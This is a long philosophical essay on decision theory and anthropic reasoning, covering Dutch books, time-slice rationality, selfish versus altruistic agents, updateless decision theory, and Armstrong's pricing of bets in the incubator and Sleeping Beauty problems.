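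Arguments about beliefs face a similar difficulty. Suppose that someone is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet. She will pay £9 for a bet that wins her £10 if Andi is under five feet, and she will accept £4 for a bet that costs her £10 if Andi is under six feet. She loses £5 if Andi is under five feet or over six, and £15 if Andi is in between. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. Yet her odd confidence might still win her money on a single bet. If Andi is under five feet, the £9 bet on its own earns her £1, and a more cautious person would have declined it.

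Pettigrew thinks a mathematical result repairs the argument when it is applied to beliefs. If we average over all the bets someone might face, then for any incoherent set of beliefs there is another set that does better on average, however the world turns out. The calculation needs a fixed scale for rating the payoffs. There is no such scale when a person's preferences change, because he rates the same evening differently in the morning and in the afternoon. Pettigrew concludes that a change in preferences can expose someone to exploitation without being irrational, and he recommends a separate argument to the same effect by Sarah Moss (2015), about people who change their minds. The missing scale also matters for Beauty, because a bet that helps her on Monday and hurts her on Tuesday is a net loss only to someone who has already decided how to compare the two days.

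Even for beliefs, not every Dutch book reveals the same fault. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) considers an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people nearly certain that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will take it tonight. A bookmaker arranges to buy a ticket from you for one cent if you take the drug. The ticket pays $1 if you can fly, and once the drug has worked he will sell it back to you for 99 cents. He also offers a side bet at even odds: you win 49 cents if you take the drug and lose 49 cents if you do not. Each offer will look fair to you when you receive it, but you will lose 49 cents whether or not you take the drug.

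Your reasoning is not mistaken. You are certain to lose only because the drug will change your mind. If you took it and then refused to buy back the ticket, you would come out 50 cents ahead. Briggs calls your condition *self-doubt*, the suspicion that your beliefs are or will become incoherent, and distinguishes it from incoherence itself. A person is incoherent over time if, for instance, her rule for responding to new evidence conflicts with what she now thinks the evidence would show. The bookmaker can then arrange bets that she loses in every possible situation, even those in which she would not have accepted them. Self-doubt may be entirely reasonable, and Briggs recommends it to people who expect to lose their memories, as Beauty does.

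Briggs's distinction between self-doubt and incoherence concerns beliefs, but we can draw a similar one for preferences. On Monday, the woman who wants pleasure now has aims that fit together, and she pays the notary because she has good reason to distrust her Tuesday self. That seems more like self-doubt. But Briggs does not treat a person's earlier and later selves as strangers. Anyone who reasons and plans needs some coherence over time, and should not adopt a rule for changing her mind that makes no sense to her now. Whether "pleasure now" is such a rule depends on how we describe it. It is if on Monday she wants Monday's pleasure, because it makes no sense for her to abandon that aim at midnight. But if she wants pleasure at whatever time it is, her aim is the same on both days.

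The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why people who do not believe in an objective ethical truth, but still try to make their values systematic, should mind being inconsistent. He is dissatisfied with the answer that they like consistency, and with the answer that traders would otherwise exploit them. A liking for consistency would be one desire to weigh against others. The woman who wants pleasure now, for example, would have to weigh it against her desire for the chocolate in front of her. Moral philosophers, however, usually treat consistency as a condition that nobody may trade away.

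### One agent or many

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that no special rational requirements link a person's earlier and later selves. In his view, what she ought to believe now does not depend directly on what she believed yesterday, and her views about what she will believe tomorrow should influence her in the same way as her views about what other people believe.

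Hedden admits that this looks wrong at first. He imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, while physicists at a conference can disagree just as widely without any of them being irrational. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. On his view, if the physicists had the same evidence, rationality would require them to agree.

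This explanation does not transfer easily to preferences. Two people can know all the same facts and still want different things, and few of us would call either one irrational. If a person's relation to her Tuesday self is like her relation to someone else, a change in her tastes overnight needs no more justification than a difference in taste between two people. Hedden's essay covers only belief, but his book *Reasons without Persons* defends the same general picture of rationality, in which a person's states at other times have no special bearing on what she must do now. On that picture, Beauty may want to bind her later selves, and they may want to escape, without any of them making a mistake.

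Hedden's main argument comes from cases in which it is unclear whether someone is the same person as before. A teletransporter in New York destroys a woman's body and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one duplicate, both or neither. Hedden thinks we can work out what the woman in Los Angeles should believe from her present evidence alone, without settling that dispute. If rationality required her to fit her beliefs to those of her earlier self, we would first have to know whether the woman in New York was her earlier self. We could instead require more agreement where the psychological connection is stronger, but Hedden doubts that anyone can turn this into a workable formula, and he does not see why the connection should bear on what is true.

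Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989). She was willing to suppose that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, but argued that people must still regard themselves as single agents because they have to act. Even at one moment, a person has conflicting desires and only one body, and so has to choose what to do. Nearly any choice also takes time to carry out, so the person has to count on their later self to finish it. For Korsgaard, a person's unity comes from this practical need and does not depend on the metaphysics.

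Korsgaard gives a good reason to want a later self who cooperates, but she does not show that the cooperation must benefit both selves. The woman who borrowed a chocolate for Monday relies on her Tuesday self to repay it, and their shared plan benefits only the Monday self. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues more narrowly against Hedden that rationality includes at least one requirement over time, to fill in the details of one's incomplete plans. This requirement also applies whatever the plan is for. Someone who has decided to spend her savings by Friday must eventually choose what to buy, even if she will be poor on Saturday.

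If a person must be one agent over time, it remains unclear which of her selves should set the agent's aims. In the proof, the agent's original U governs everything that follows because it came first. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, asks whether early preferences deserve this authority. He gives the example of wanting to spend five minutes on social media while knowing that, once he has logged on, he will want to stay for half an hour. A resolute chooser plans to leave after five minutes and does so. That seems sensible for an afternoon, but if she planned her whole life this way, she could never act on a new preference, even if she had become a parent and come to love a child she once did not want. Pettigrew does not see why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

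Pettigrew prefers to treat a person as a group of her selves at different times. Whichever self is deciding should use a weighted average of all their utility functions. In Pettigrew's earlier book, a woman called Aneri is choosing between a conservation job, which allows some independence, and the police, which allows very little. She values conformity slightly more than independence. She knows that police work would make her value conformity more strongly, and that she would then be a little happier as an officer than she would be in conservation. If she gives her present self most of the weight, her choices may shift as a new self becomes the present one, and a trader could exploit the shift. Fixed weights would prevent this. Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to fix them is to make them equal, and he objects that a person would then have to decide partly on behalf of remote selves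 with whom she has little in common. Consistency could require her to keep whatever weights she chose, but unequal weights would also meet that requirement.

### When there is no earlier self

Beauty can ask what she wanted on Sunday, but the people in the incubator have no earlier preferences to preserve. Beluga pointed out in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* that it is meaningless to ask what price they should have committed to in advance. It is at least an open question whether Hedden's duplicates are continuing an earlier life.

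The incubator could create people who want the largest total winnings or people who want the largest average. Each group could keep its preferences, and the price that follows from them, without ever wanting to revise its plans. Someone who wants money "for me" has not yet said which group's preferences she shares, if either.

Beluga tried to fill the gap with a benevolent creator who programs a maximum price into everyone before the coin toss. This works for total and average utilitarians, because everyone the creator might make has the same goal, so the creator can adopt it and work out the price for them. But if the coin lands tails, the two selfish people want different things, so the creator would first have to decide how to combine their winnings.

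## The view that selfish preferences do not survive reflection

The benevolent creator has to make two people selfish before he can decide how to combine their winnings. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai described three ways to build a selfish agent, hoping they would help to explain human selfishness. He concluded that the kinds of agent people could plausibly have started out as would want to change themselves.

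### Three ways to build a selfish agent

The simplest design for a selfish agent is a utility function over its own perceptions. Dai's model is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable explanation of its inputs and acts to get the inputs it values most. Such an agent cares only about what it perceives, so if it liked ducks, a drug that made it see ducks would satisfy it as well as real ducks. People seem similar. One reader of Dai's post found selfishness unsurprising, since each of us is wired to a single nervous system, feels only our own pleasures and pains, and so tends to care only about those.

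Another design builds a detailed description of the agent into a world-determined utility function from the start. An agent called Alice, for example, ranks whole worlds by how well they go for a person who fits Alice's description, and nothing she learns later changes the ranking.

In Dai's remaining design, the agent also ranks whole worlds. It begins by caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. After a few years, only the agent itself has made all of its observations, so it has become selfish without needing a description of itself.

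The agent that values its perceptions and the agent whose concern narrows both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, the first because new information changes its beliefs and the second because it changes its values. A simplified AIXI, which is an agent of the first kind, might consider only two environments, one for heads and one for tails, each with a probability of one half. When it hears "tails", it raises the probability of the tails environment to 1, so paying would only lose it $100. The agent whose concern narrows keeps the original probabilities, as UDT requires, but it no longer cares about the person who would receive $10,000 on heads, because that person did not hear "tails". Each agent would have acted beforehand to prevent its own refusal, so neither is reflectively consistent.

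Some readers doubted that AIXI would refuse. One suggested that it would pay if its utility function added up the revenue of all its copies across a multiverse. Another replied that Omega could use the parity of the quadrillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. That digit is the same in every universe, so if its parity is unfavorable, no copy gains from paying. An agent that did not yet know the digit would still benefit from committing to pay.

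Alice has no such trouble, because she has the same utility function before and after the toss. Dai objected that she is not a good model of a human being, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. He thought we might have become like Alice later, by changing ourselves.

A reader answered that a brain doesn't need a description of the person it values if it can point to that person. A file offset, a number giving the position of some data, locates the right data as long as it is used on the right computer. Similarly, a brain can value "this person" and rely on being inside the person it values. This plausibly explains how a baby could be selfish without having a description of itself. But the same offset locates different data on another computer, and if a machine copies the baby, each copy's brain will point to a different person.

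### The copying case

Dai's second example involves copying and doesn't need Omega. A machine is about to copy a woman who is an egoist and cares only about pleasure she will feel herself. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other copy.

Suppose she expects to be either copy with a probability of one half. Before the copying, she values the two policies as follows:

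- If the chooser keeps the pleasure, ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5.
- If the chooser gives it away, ½ · 0 + ½ · 2 = 1.

The woman wants the chooser to give. But the chooser will know which copy she is, and since she is an egoist too, she will take the one unit for herself. The woman can foresee this, so she would sacrifice up to half a unit of pleasure to become someone whose copies will give.

This result depends on how much she cares about each copy, which Dai takes for granted. She cares about them equally because she thinks she is equally likely to be either. If she gives the chooser a weight of w and the other copy 1 − w, keeping is worth w to her and giving is worth 2(1 − w), so she prefers giving only if w is below 2/3. If she identifies completely with the chooser, perhaps because the chooser will wake up in the woman's own bed, keeping is worth 1 and giving is worth 0, so the two agree.

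They agree only because the copy in the woman's own bed makes the choice. If the copy in the other bed chooses, the woman will want her to give, because the two units will go to the copy in the woman's own bed, but the chooser will keep the one unit. To guarantee agreement whichever copy chooses, the woman would have to care at least twice as much about each copy as about the other, which is possible only if she cares about neither. Dai's example does assume equal concern, then, but an egoist can't guarantee agreement by dropping that assumption.

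She could still be consistent if both copies kept her original preferences. If she favours the copy in her own bed, both copies would have to favour that one, and the copy in the other bed would put someone else's interests before her own. Few people would call that second copy selfish. Armstrong has remarked that selfishness is not a stable concept, and this example supports him. When an egoist's copies learn which copy they are, their preferences change as well as their information.

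### Freezing or rewinding

Suppose an agent whose concern is narrowing notices that this will continue. Dai thought that an AI of this kind would judge the problem by its present values and stop them from changing again, which he called freezing. This would make it an agent like Alice. A human might instead decide that she should never have let her observations change her values, and undo the changes, which Dai called rewinding. If she rewinds to the time before her first observation, she will care about everyone again and no longer be selfish.

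Either remedy would solve the copying case. If the woman freezes her values before the machine copies her, she will go on caring about everyone who shares her history up to that moment. That includes both copies, so the chooser will give. If she rewinds instead, she will care about everybody, so the chooser will also give.

The difference shows when the other person is a stranger. Offered one unit of pleasure for herself or two for the stranger, the woman with frozen values takes the one unit, while the woman with rewound values gives the stranger two. They also respond differently to news they have already received. A woman who freezes her values after Omega has announced tails will refuse to pay, because she has already stopped caring about what happens on heads, while a woman who rewinds them will pay.

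Both women will be content with their decisions from now on, so reflective consistency gives neither of them a reason to prefer the other's remedy. Dai wrote that people judge themselves by the decision theory they already have and also by something he found mysterious and called "normativity" or "philosophy", which might lead them to conclude that their values went wrong long ago. He did not know which remedy was right. He added that a person might adopt neither and keep an "irrational" way of deciding, valuing it because the alternatives seem too alien.

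Rewinding leads to altruism only if the agent began by caring about everyone, which Dai assumed for the sake of a concrete example. An agent that values its own perceptions never cared about other people for their own sake. If it rewinds, it can recover at most its former uncertainty about whose perceptions will be its own. It might then treat people more evenly, but only because it could be any of them.

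### Caring about one particular person

A reader of the post thought Dai was using the word "selfish" oddly. In the usual sense, the reader wrote, a selfish agent cares about the welfare of a particular individual, including what would have happened to that individual if things had gone differently. An agent can do this consistently, and it need not be the individual it cares about. Another reader imagined an agent that travels in the backpack of the person it looks after.

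Dai replied that he meant caring about a particular individual "that happens to be myself", not just caring about a particular individual. Some philosophers have defended a similar distinction. Guillot and O'Brien (2022) argue that a person's special concern for herself comes from relating to a certain human being as *me*, and not merely as that human being. They are answering Kieran Setiya, who is sceptical about reasons for such concern. In their view, this concern serves no further purpose, and a self-conscious creature must have it before she can be concerned about anything else.

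Suppose Beauty wakes up having forgotten her own name and reads in a newspaper that Beauty will have a painful operation tomorrow. If she valued Beauty's welfare the way the agent in the backpack does, she would be alarmed at once. A selfish person would be alarmed only when she found out that she was Beauty.

A reader who accepts all this could still recommend that Beauty act on the fixed preference, whatever she feels. But if a machine is going to copy her, "a particular individual" is no longer precise enough. A description of Beauty that mentions only her life so far will fit both copies, so an agent with that description in its utility function will care about both. For the agent to care about only one, somebody has to add a detail before the copying, such as which bed that copy will wake up in. The other copy will have no selfish reason to accept that detail.

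### The case for accepting inconsistency

One can also deny that the egoist has anything to fix. Anthony DiGiovanni defends this position at length, beginning with *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). Anthropically updating EDT means following evidential decision theory while also revising one's beliefs by SIA or a broad form of SSA. In a well-known argument against this combination, Beauty is offered one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. She finds each bet attractive when it is offered, but together they lose money however the coin lands.

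DiGiovanni replies that Beauty never chooses the losing combination. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she cannot, the Sunday bet is already in the past when she wakes, and she can only take or refuse the second, which is worth taking given what she now believes. A similar defence is open to the woman in the copying case. If she can bind the chooser, she should. If she cannot, the chooser is under no commitment and has no reason of her own to give up the pleasure.

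DiGiovanni admits that he cannot refute someone who accepts as a basic principle that a decision should always be the one that looked best before any evidence came in. But then the losing bets do not support the principle, since they trouble only people who already believe it. He does not see why he should still give weight to a world in which the coin landed the other way, because that world does not exist.

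He also argues that refusing to revise one's beliefs does not guarantee consistency, especially for selfish people. In an example he adapts from Carlsmith, ten people enter a room and God picks one at random. God then tosses a fair coin. On heads, only the chosen person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Each person in a red jacket may accept a bet that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails.

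If C is 4, the bet pays $5. Before the toss, a selfish woman in the room has a one in twenty chance of winning $5 and a one in two chance of losing $1. She expects to lose 25 cents by accepting, so she would like to commit to refusing. Then she finds that she has a red jacket. Under the narrowest form of SSA, she can rule out only worlds in which nobody sees what she sees. Somebody gets a red jacket whichever way the coin lands, so she still gives heads a probability of one half. She now expects to gain $2 and accepts.

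If she had revised her belief in the ordinary way, her probability for heads would have fallen to 1/11, because a red jacket was ten times as likely on tails, and she would have refused. An altruist who cares about everyone's money, and expects everyone in a red jacket to decide alike, can keep heads at one half and still refuse, because she counts ten losses on tails.

| Person in a red jacket | Probability of heads | Expected gain when C is 4 | Accepts if |
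|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, does not revise | 1/2 | +$2.00 | C is above 0 |
| Selfish, revises | 1/11 | −$0.45 | C is above 9 |
| Altruist, does not revise | 1/2 | −$2.50 | C is above 9 |

The last column gives the value of C above which the bet looks worthwhile. Before the toss, the bet was worthwhile for anyone only if C was above 9. A person who chose her beliefs to avoid inconsistency would therefore need a probability of 1/11 if she was selfish and 1/2 if she was an altruist, on the same evidence about the same coin. DiGiovanni finds this bizarre, because what a person believes about a coin should not depend on whose money she cares about.

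### One decision-maker or several

The general principle behind this defence comes from Hedden. A comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes Hedden's observation that several people can each act rationally and still predictably bring about a result that is bad for all of them. Inferring irrationality from a sure loss requires assuming that this cannot happen with one person's successive selves, and Hedden denies that assumption.

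DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, applies the idea to plans. The person who makes a plan and the person who later carries it out have different evidence, so he treats them as different decision-makers. The earlier one can bind the later one, or turn down a tempting offer because she foresees what the later one will do. But in his view, forming an intention does not by itself oblige the later self to follow through, just as endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it.

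One objection is that we rely on our intentions all the time. DiGiovanni answers that usually either nothing relevant changes between the plan and the act, or the intention does determine what happens next. For example, someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym has some momentum that helps her exercise once she arrives, and someone who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. He doubts that a resolution to take only one box of money would be as effective once the person sees two open boxes.

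Carlsmith put the opposing intuition well in discussing Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to the city only if he can tell that you will pay him when you arrive. In the desert, you would gladly rig a bomb to blow off your arm if you failed to pay. Carlsmith asks why not skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni replies with a story about your mother, who values your survival as much as you do. She meets you both in the city, where the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. You are already safe, and nobody would ask why she doesn't simply burn the money.

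The comparison is persuasive only if your later self is as separate from you as your mother is. Unlike her, you asked for the ride, and the driver took you because of what he saw in you. DiGiovanni would say that this gives your earlier self a reason to make your later self pay, but gives your later self no reason to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* focuses on people whose choices serve their lasting concerns badly, and allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented that she has no such concerns. A traveller who wants both to live and to keep her money has lasting concerns. The egoist's copies are closer to the fragmented case, since each wants pleasure for a different person.

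### Agents whose predecessors bound them

Dai continued to regard the problem as unsolved. In 2023 he listed it first among the open problems for updateless decision theory, which avoids it only by assuming that agents have no indexical values. The following year he raised it with DiGiovanni in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*.

Dai imagined someone who expects her future self to act against her present wishes. She does not want to bind that self to an exact policy, because it will be better at working out what to do. If she can, she should instead make herself updateless and give up her indexical values. Dai expected this situation to be common, so most agents at most times would be descended from someone who had made this change. He found it strange that there should be so few selfish, updating agents if they are reasoning correctly.

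DiGiovanni did not find it strange, since the other agents' predecessors had bound them not to update and nobody had bound him. He agreed that a person should make herself updateless if she expects to benefit, but only relative to the beliefs she holds when she makes the change. Dai recognized this as a version of freezing, and asked why one should stop there. Suppose you resolve today that if you ever decide to become updateless, you will go by today's beliefs. When you do decide, you may reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had heard of the idea, and that only a historical accident prevented it. You could then act as if you had made it at fifteen. You could repeat this reasoning for earlier and earlier times, moving towards a complete rewind.

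DiGiovanni did not think there was an accident to correct. A hypothetical predecessor who chose between plans before she knew who she was might call his choices a mistake, but he does not share her point of view. Another participant doubted freezing one's values for much the same reason that Pettigrew distrusts planning a whole life in advance, and added that your future self may see its new values as a discovery about who it should be.

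Paul Christiano, a researcher who has written about several of these puzzles, thinks much of the disagreement over updatelessness is about words. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, excerpted in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he said the two sides differ mainly in which questions interest them and what they mean by words like "right". This fits much of the exchange between Dai and DiGiovanni, who agree about what an egoist should do before a machine copies her. But they could still advise the chooser differently if she had made no commitment and had to choose between taking one unit and giving two.

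DiGiovanni allows that it may be sensible to talk yourself into updatelessness in advance. But he objects to using that benefit to justify a view about anthropic cases like the incubator, where the agent never had a chance to do so in advance.

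## The argument that a selfish agent should pay one half

The people in the incubator never had a chance to make plans, but they still have to decide what to pay for the ticket. Armstrong first argued that the selfish ones should pay up to 50 cents. He has since concluded that there are two kinds of selfish agent, who should pay different prices, but his original argument is still the fullest case for paying one half.

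### Borrowing the average utilitarian's price

Armstrong could not use consistency to derive a price for the selfish buyers, because they have no common goal when the coin lands tails. Beauty likewise has no goal common to her two wakings if she is a hedonist who cares very little about tomorrow.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, compared a selfish agent with an average utilitarian. Suppose everyone buys at price x. The selfish agent loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, and her double's ticket makes no difference to her. The average utilitarian has the same loss and gain, because on tails she averages two equal gains. If everyone refuses, both kinds of agent get nothing. Each choice therefore has the same utility for both of them in each world, even though the average utilitarian cares about her double.

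Armstrong then added an axiom of *isomorphic decisions*. Under this axiom, agents should choose alike in any two situations that share a setup and allow the same combinations of linked choices, provided that each combination is worth as much to them in one situation as in the other and that everyone involved knows this. The setup includes the possible worlds and their probabilities, the number of agents in each world, and the choices they face. The selfish buyer should therefore weight the two worlds equally and pay up to 1/2, as the average utilitarian does. The axiom does not require the selfish buyer to choose as the total utilitarian does, whose gain on tails is different, at 2(1 − x).

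The disputed step is giving each world a weight of one half. The average utilitarian can take these weights directly from the coin, because she cares about both worlds whether or not she is in them. The selfish buyer cares about a world only if she is in it, so it is less clear that her chance of being the person who loses x equals the coin's chance of landing heads. The axiom lets her adopt the average utilitarian's weights without asking who she would have been if the coin had landed the other way.

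In the waking case, averaging can be natural. Armstrong imagined that Beauty takes her winnings as chocolate, eats it at once, and values remembering the pleasure. On tails she eats chocolate on two days, but the drug leaves her with the memory of only one. On Sunday she would therefore want to pay no more than 1/2 at each waking, and to be consistent she would have to keep to that limit when she wakes. This reason for averaging does not apply to the people in the incubator, because they will not later become one person with one set of memories.

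### Half altruist, half rival

Armstrong also reached the price of one half by treating a selfish person as a mixture of a total utilitarian and Sleeping Anti-Beauty, who wants money for herself and hates her double. Perhaps they live in a civilization that allows only one copy of a person, and will have to fight to the death a week after the experiment. On tails, each gains 1 − x from her ticket but minds her double's equal gain just as much, so the tails world is worth nothing to her at any price. On heads she loses x, so she will not pay anything for the ticket.

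If we add up what the total utilitarian and the rival want, the double's money cancels out. Half of this sum is what a selfish person wants. Their expected utilities from buying are:

- Total utilitarian: ½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2
- Rival: ½(−x) + ½ · 0 = −x/2

The average of these is 1/2 − x, which is zero when x is 1/2. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a selfish person should pay 2/3, as the total utilitarian does, because mixing the total utilitarian's preferences with those of someone who pays nothing ought to lower the price.

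In the discussion under *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga replied that the result depends on how we define hatred. Suppose heads is equally likely to fill either of two cells, and consider the money in one of them. There are four equally likely cases: heads with a person in this cell, heads with a person in the other cell, and two tails cases with people in both. Someone who cares only about the money in this cell has an expected utility of ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x), so she pays up to 2/3. If her rival counterpart wants as much money as possible in this cell and as little as possible in the other, the mixture still works. But this rival is indifferent to every price, because she welcomes the other person's loss when only the other cell is filled.

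This rivalry differs from the one Armstrong described because it includes hating someone who exists only if you don't. Beluga then limited the hatred to a double who exists alongside you. That rival pays nothing, as Armstrong said she should. But the altruist in the mixture must now also ignore the worlds in which her own cell is empty. Her expected utility is then ¼(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x), which makes her price 4/5 instead of 2/3. A participant who defended the mixture saw no difference between this altruist and an ordinary one, because a total utilitarian would not mind exchanging one utility function for the other.

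Both calculations are correct. In Armstrong's, the selfish person, the altruist and the rival are all certain to be present on heads, and each loses x. In Beluga's, the cell may be empty on heads, in which case the selfish person loses nothing. The mixture therefore gives a price of 1/2 only if we already accept Armstrong's way of counting the loss on heads.

The egoist who would pay Omega counts it that way because he feels no connection to the person who might have been in his cell instead. He also reasons that anyone in the other cell will pay and win exactly as much as he does. Since he cannot gain at that person's expense and does not care whether the person exists, he decides as an average utilitarian would.

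This explains why he doesn't count the second ticket on tails as his own. It doesn't fully explain the price, because he still must weigh a loss on heads against a gain on tails, and by his own account one of them would happen to someone else. Another participant replied that as long as he doesn't know how the coin landed, he must decide how much to care about each person he might be. On tails he might be either of two people. He would pay 2/3 if he added their winnings and 1/2 if he averaged them, and his lack of connection to people in other worlds doesn't determine which he should do.

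### Behind the veil of ignorance

Economists had already studied how a self-interested person should choose if she might turn out to be anybody. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, traces the idea to William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, who independently arrived at it in the 1940s and 1950s. They imagined a person with an equal chance of becoming each member of society. Vickrey later described her as an immigrant who could end up in anyone's position. If she maximizes her expected utility, she will favour the society with the highest average utility.

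Vickrey and Harsanyi judged which policies are fair by asking people to imagine not knowing who they are, a condition John Rawls called a *veil of ignorance*. The buyer in the incubator really is behind such a veil, since she doesn't know which person she is or whether there is another. If she treats her situation as a lottery over the people who exist, she is certain to be the one person on heads and equally likely to be either person on tails. Her expected utility is ½(−x) + ½(1 − x), so she pays up to 1/2.

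Hammond extends the lottery to everyone who might exist and gives non-existence a utility of zero. The number of places in this lottery is fixed, so the average over all the places ranks societies in the same order as the total over the people who exist. In the incubator there are two places, one of which is empty on heads. The buyer's expected utility is then

½[½(−x) + ½ · 0] + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x,

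and she pays up to 2/3.

Thomas (2016) argues in *Topics in Population Ethics* that what we should conclude from the veil of ignorance generally depends on how good or bad a chance of non-existence is for a person. This matters a great deal when a decision affects how many people there will be, but buying a ticket does not affect that. The second place is empty on heads whatever anyone pays, so valuing it at −100 or +100 instead of zero would add the same amount to buying and to refusing, and the price would still be 2/3. The two prices differ only because one lottery includes the empty place and the other leaves it out. The veil by itself gives the selfish buyer no reason to prefer either lottery.

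### Psy-Kosh's problem

The isomorphic decisions axiom can also be tested on cases where nobody's existence depends on a coin toss. A forum user, Psy-Kosh, devised one in which ten people want to raise money for children in Africa. An organizer puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads he picks one person at random to be a "decider", and on tails he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many deciders there are, and asks the deciders to say "yea" or "nay". If they all say "nay", he donates $700. If they all say "yea", he donates $1,000 on tails but $100 on heads. If they disagree, he donates nothing.

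Before the toss, "yea" would raise ½ · $1,000 + ½ · $100 = $550 on average, so the group should agree on "nay", which raises $700 for certain. Then one of them learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so her probability for tails rises to 90 per cent. She now seems to expect 0.9 · $1,000 + 0.1 · $100 = $910 from "yea", and wants to abandon the plan.

The case involves no copying or amnesia, and her new probability is correct. Her mistake is to give herself credit for the whole donation on tails, when nine people produce it together. If she counts only a ninth of that donation, "yea" is worth 0.9 · $1,000/9 + 0.1 · $100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 · $700/9 + 0.1 · $700 = $140, so she should keep to the plan. Armstrong blamed the puzzle on standard decision theory, which cannot properly handle identical agents who follow the same policy.

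Another forum user, Manfred, asked what selfish people would do in a similar game. In his version the organizer pays the deciders and gives the others nothing. Every decider who says "nay" gets $700. For "yea", the single decider on heads gets $100, and the nine on tails get $1,000 each. Before the players know their roles, each of them can calculate:

- "Yea": ½ · 1/10 · $100 + ½ · 9/10 · $1,000 = $455
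- "Nay": ½ · 1/10 · $700 + ½ · 9/10 · $700 = $350

At first Manfred thought this counted against the axiom, since selfish players should say "yea" while the charity's supporters should say "nay". Armstrong pointed out that he was comparing selfish players with people devoted to a cause, not with average utilitarians. An average utilitarian who cares about the ten players' own money would divide $100 by ten on heads and $9,000 by ten on tails, so "yea" is worth ½ · $10 + ½ · $900 = $455 to her, while "nay" is worth ½ · $70 + ½ · $630 = $350. These figures match the selfish players', and Manfred agreed that he had translated the problem wrongly.

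The match supports the axiom less than it might seem to. There are ten people whichever way the coin lands, so a total utilitarian's figures are ten times an average utilitarian's, and she says "yea" too. The game therefore can't show whether selfish people should follow the average or the total when the number of people depends on the coin, as it does in the incubator.

### Manfred's objections

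Manfred next altered the incubator so that the two people on tails would never share a world. The machine now tosses two coins. It creates one person after heads-heads, nobody after heads-tails, and one person after tails-heads or tails-tails. As before, there are three possible people, all equally likely to exist, and two of them would hold winning tickets. Each is now alone in her world. If everyone buys at price x, the average utilitarian's expected utility is ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x), so she pays up to 2/3.

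If the selfish buyer copies the average utilitarian, her price also rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But her double's ticket never affected her money, so it is hard to see why she should care whether the double is in the next room or in another possible world. Manfred concluded that something was wrong with the axiom, which did not then mention the setup.

Armstrong replied that an average utilitarian does care who is in her world. He then strengthened the axiom by requiring both cases to have the same setup, including the number of people in each world, so it no longer compares Manfred's case with the original. This protects the axiom but gives the selfish buyer no reason of her own to raise her price. Someone who follows SSA does have a reason, because in the altered case she rules out the empty world and is left with three equally likely ones, two of which are tails, so her probability for tails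 is 2/3. Manfred assumed that in both cases you should think yourself equally likely to be any of the three people, which a defender of SSA would deny.

Manfred's other criticism of the axiom does not depend on that assumption. Two agents could face the same choices, with the same probabilities and the same utilities of −x and 1 − x, but combine the utilities differently. One might weight the worlds equally, while the other might give tails twice the weight of heads and pay 2/3. The axiom does not specify how an agent should combine her utilities, and a selfish buyer might want to give more weight to the world that contains more people she could be.

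In another exchange, Manfred described two problems that use candy bars, so that only the winner's own enjoyment counts. In both, a fair coin creates one person on heads and two on tails. In the first, you are equally likely to be any of the three. In the second, you have a 1/2 chance of being the person on heads and a 1/4 chance of being each person on tails. To get the most candy on average, you should pay up to 2/3 of a bar for a bet on tails in the first problem and 1/2 in the second. Armstrong's selfish agent considers only the coin and pays 1/2 in both, while an agent who added up everyone's winnings would pay 2/3 in both. Manfred argued that neither agent consistently maximizes her expected candy.

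Armstrong answered that the coin and the number of people already determine these probabilities for anyone who has chosen a rule such as SSA or SIA. Someone who follows SSA could assign a probability of 1/3 to being each person only if the coin had a two-thirds chance of landing tails, in which case Armstrong's agent would also pay 2/3. Manfred objected that he had specified a fair coin.

With a fair coin, however, SIA gives the probabilities in the first problem and SSA gives those in the second, so nobody who sticks to one rule will face both problems. The objection therefore depends only on the first. If SIA is correct, Armstrong's selfish agent pays too little and gets less candy on average than she could. Armstrong regards anthropic probabilities only as tools for making decisions, so he would not accept that they can show her price is wrong. But then he needs another explanation of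 why a price of 1/2 serves her interests best.

### Learning which room she is in

Wei Dai asked what happens when the selfish buyer learns which room she is in. In his version, the only person is always in Room 1 if the coin lands heads, and Rooms 1 and 2 are both occupied if it lands tails. Someone tells the buyer that she is in Room 1 and offers her a ticket that pays $1 on heads, instead of the usual ticket that pays on tails.

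Armstrong calculated two prices. Before she knows her room, the buyer can decide what she will pay if she turns out to be in Room 1. On heads she will certainly be there and will gain 1 − x. On tails she has an even chance of being there, so she expects to lose only x/2. She breaks even where

½(1 − x) + ½(−x/2) = 0, so x = 2/3.

Once she has heard that she is in Room 1, she will lose all of x if the coin landed tails. She now breaks even where

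½(1 − x) + ½(−x) = 0, so x = 1/2.

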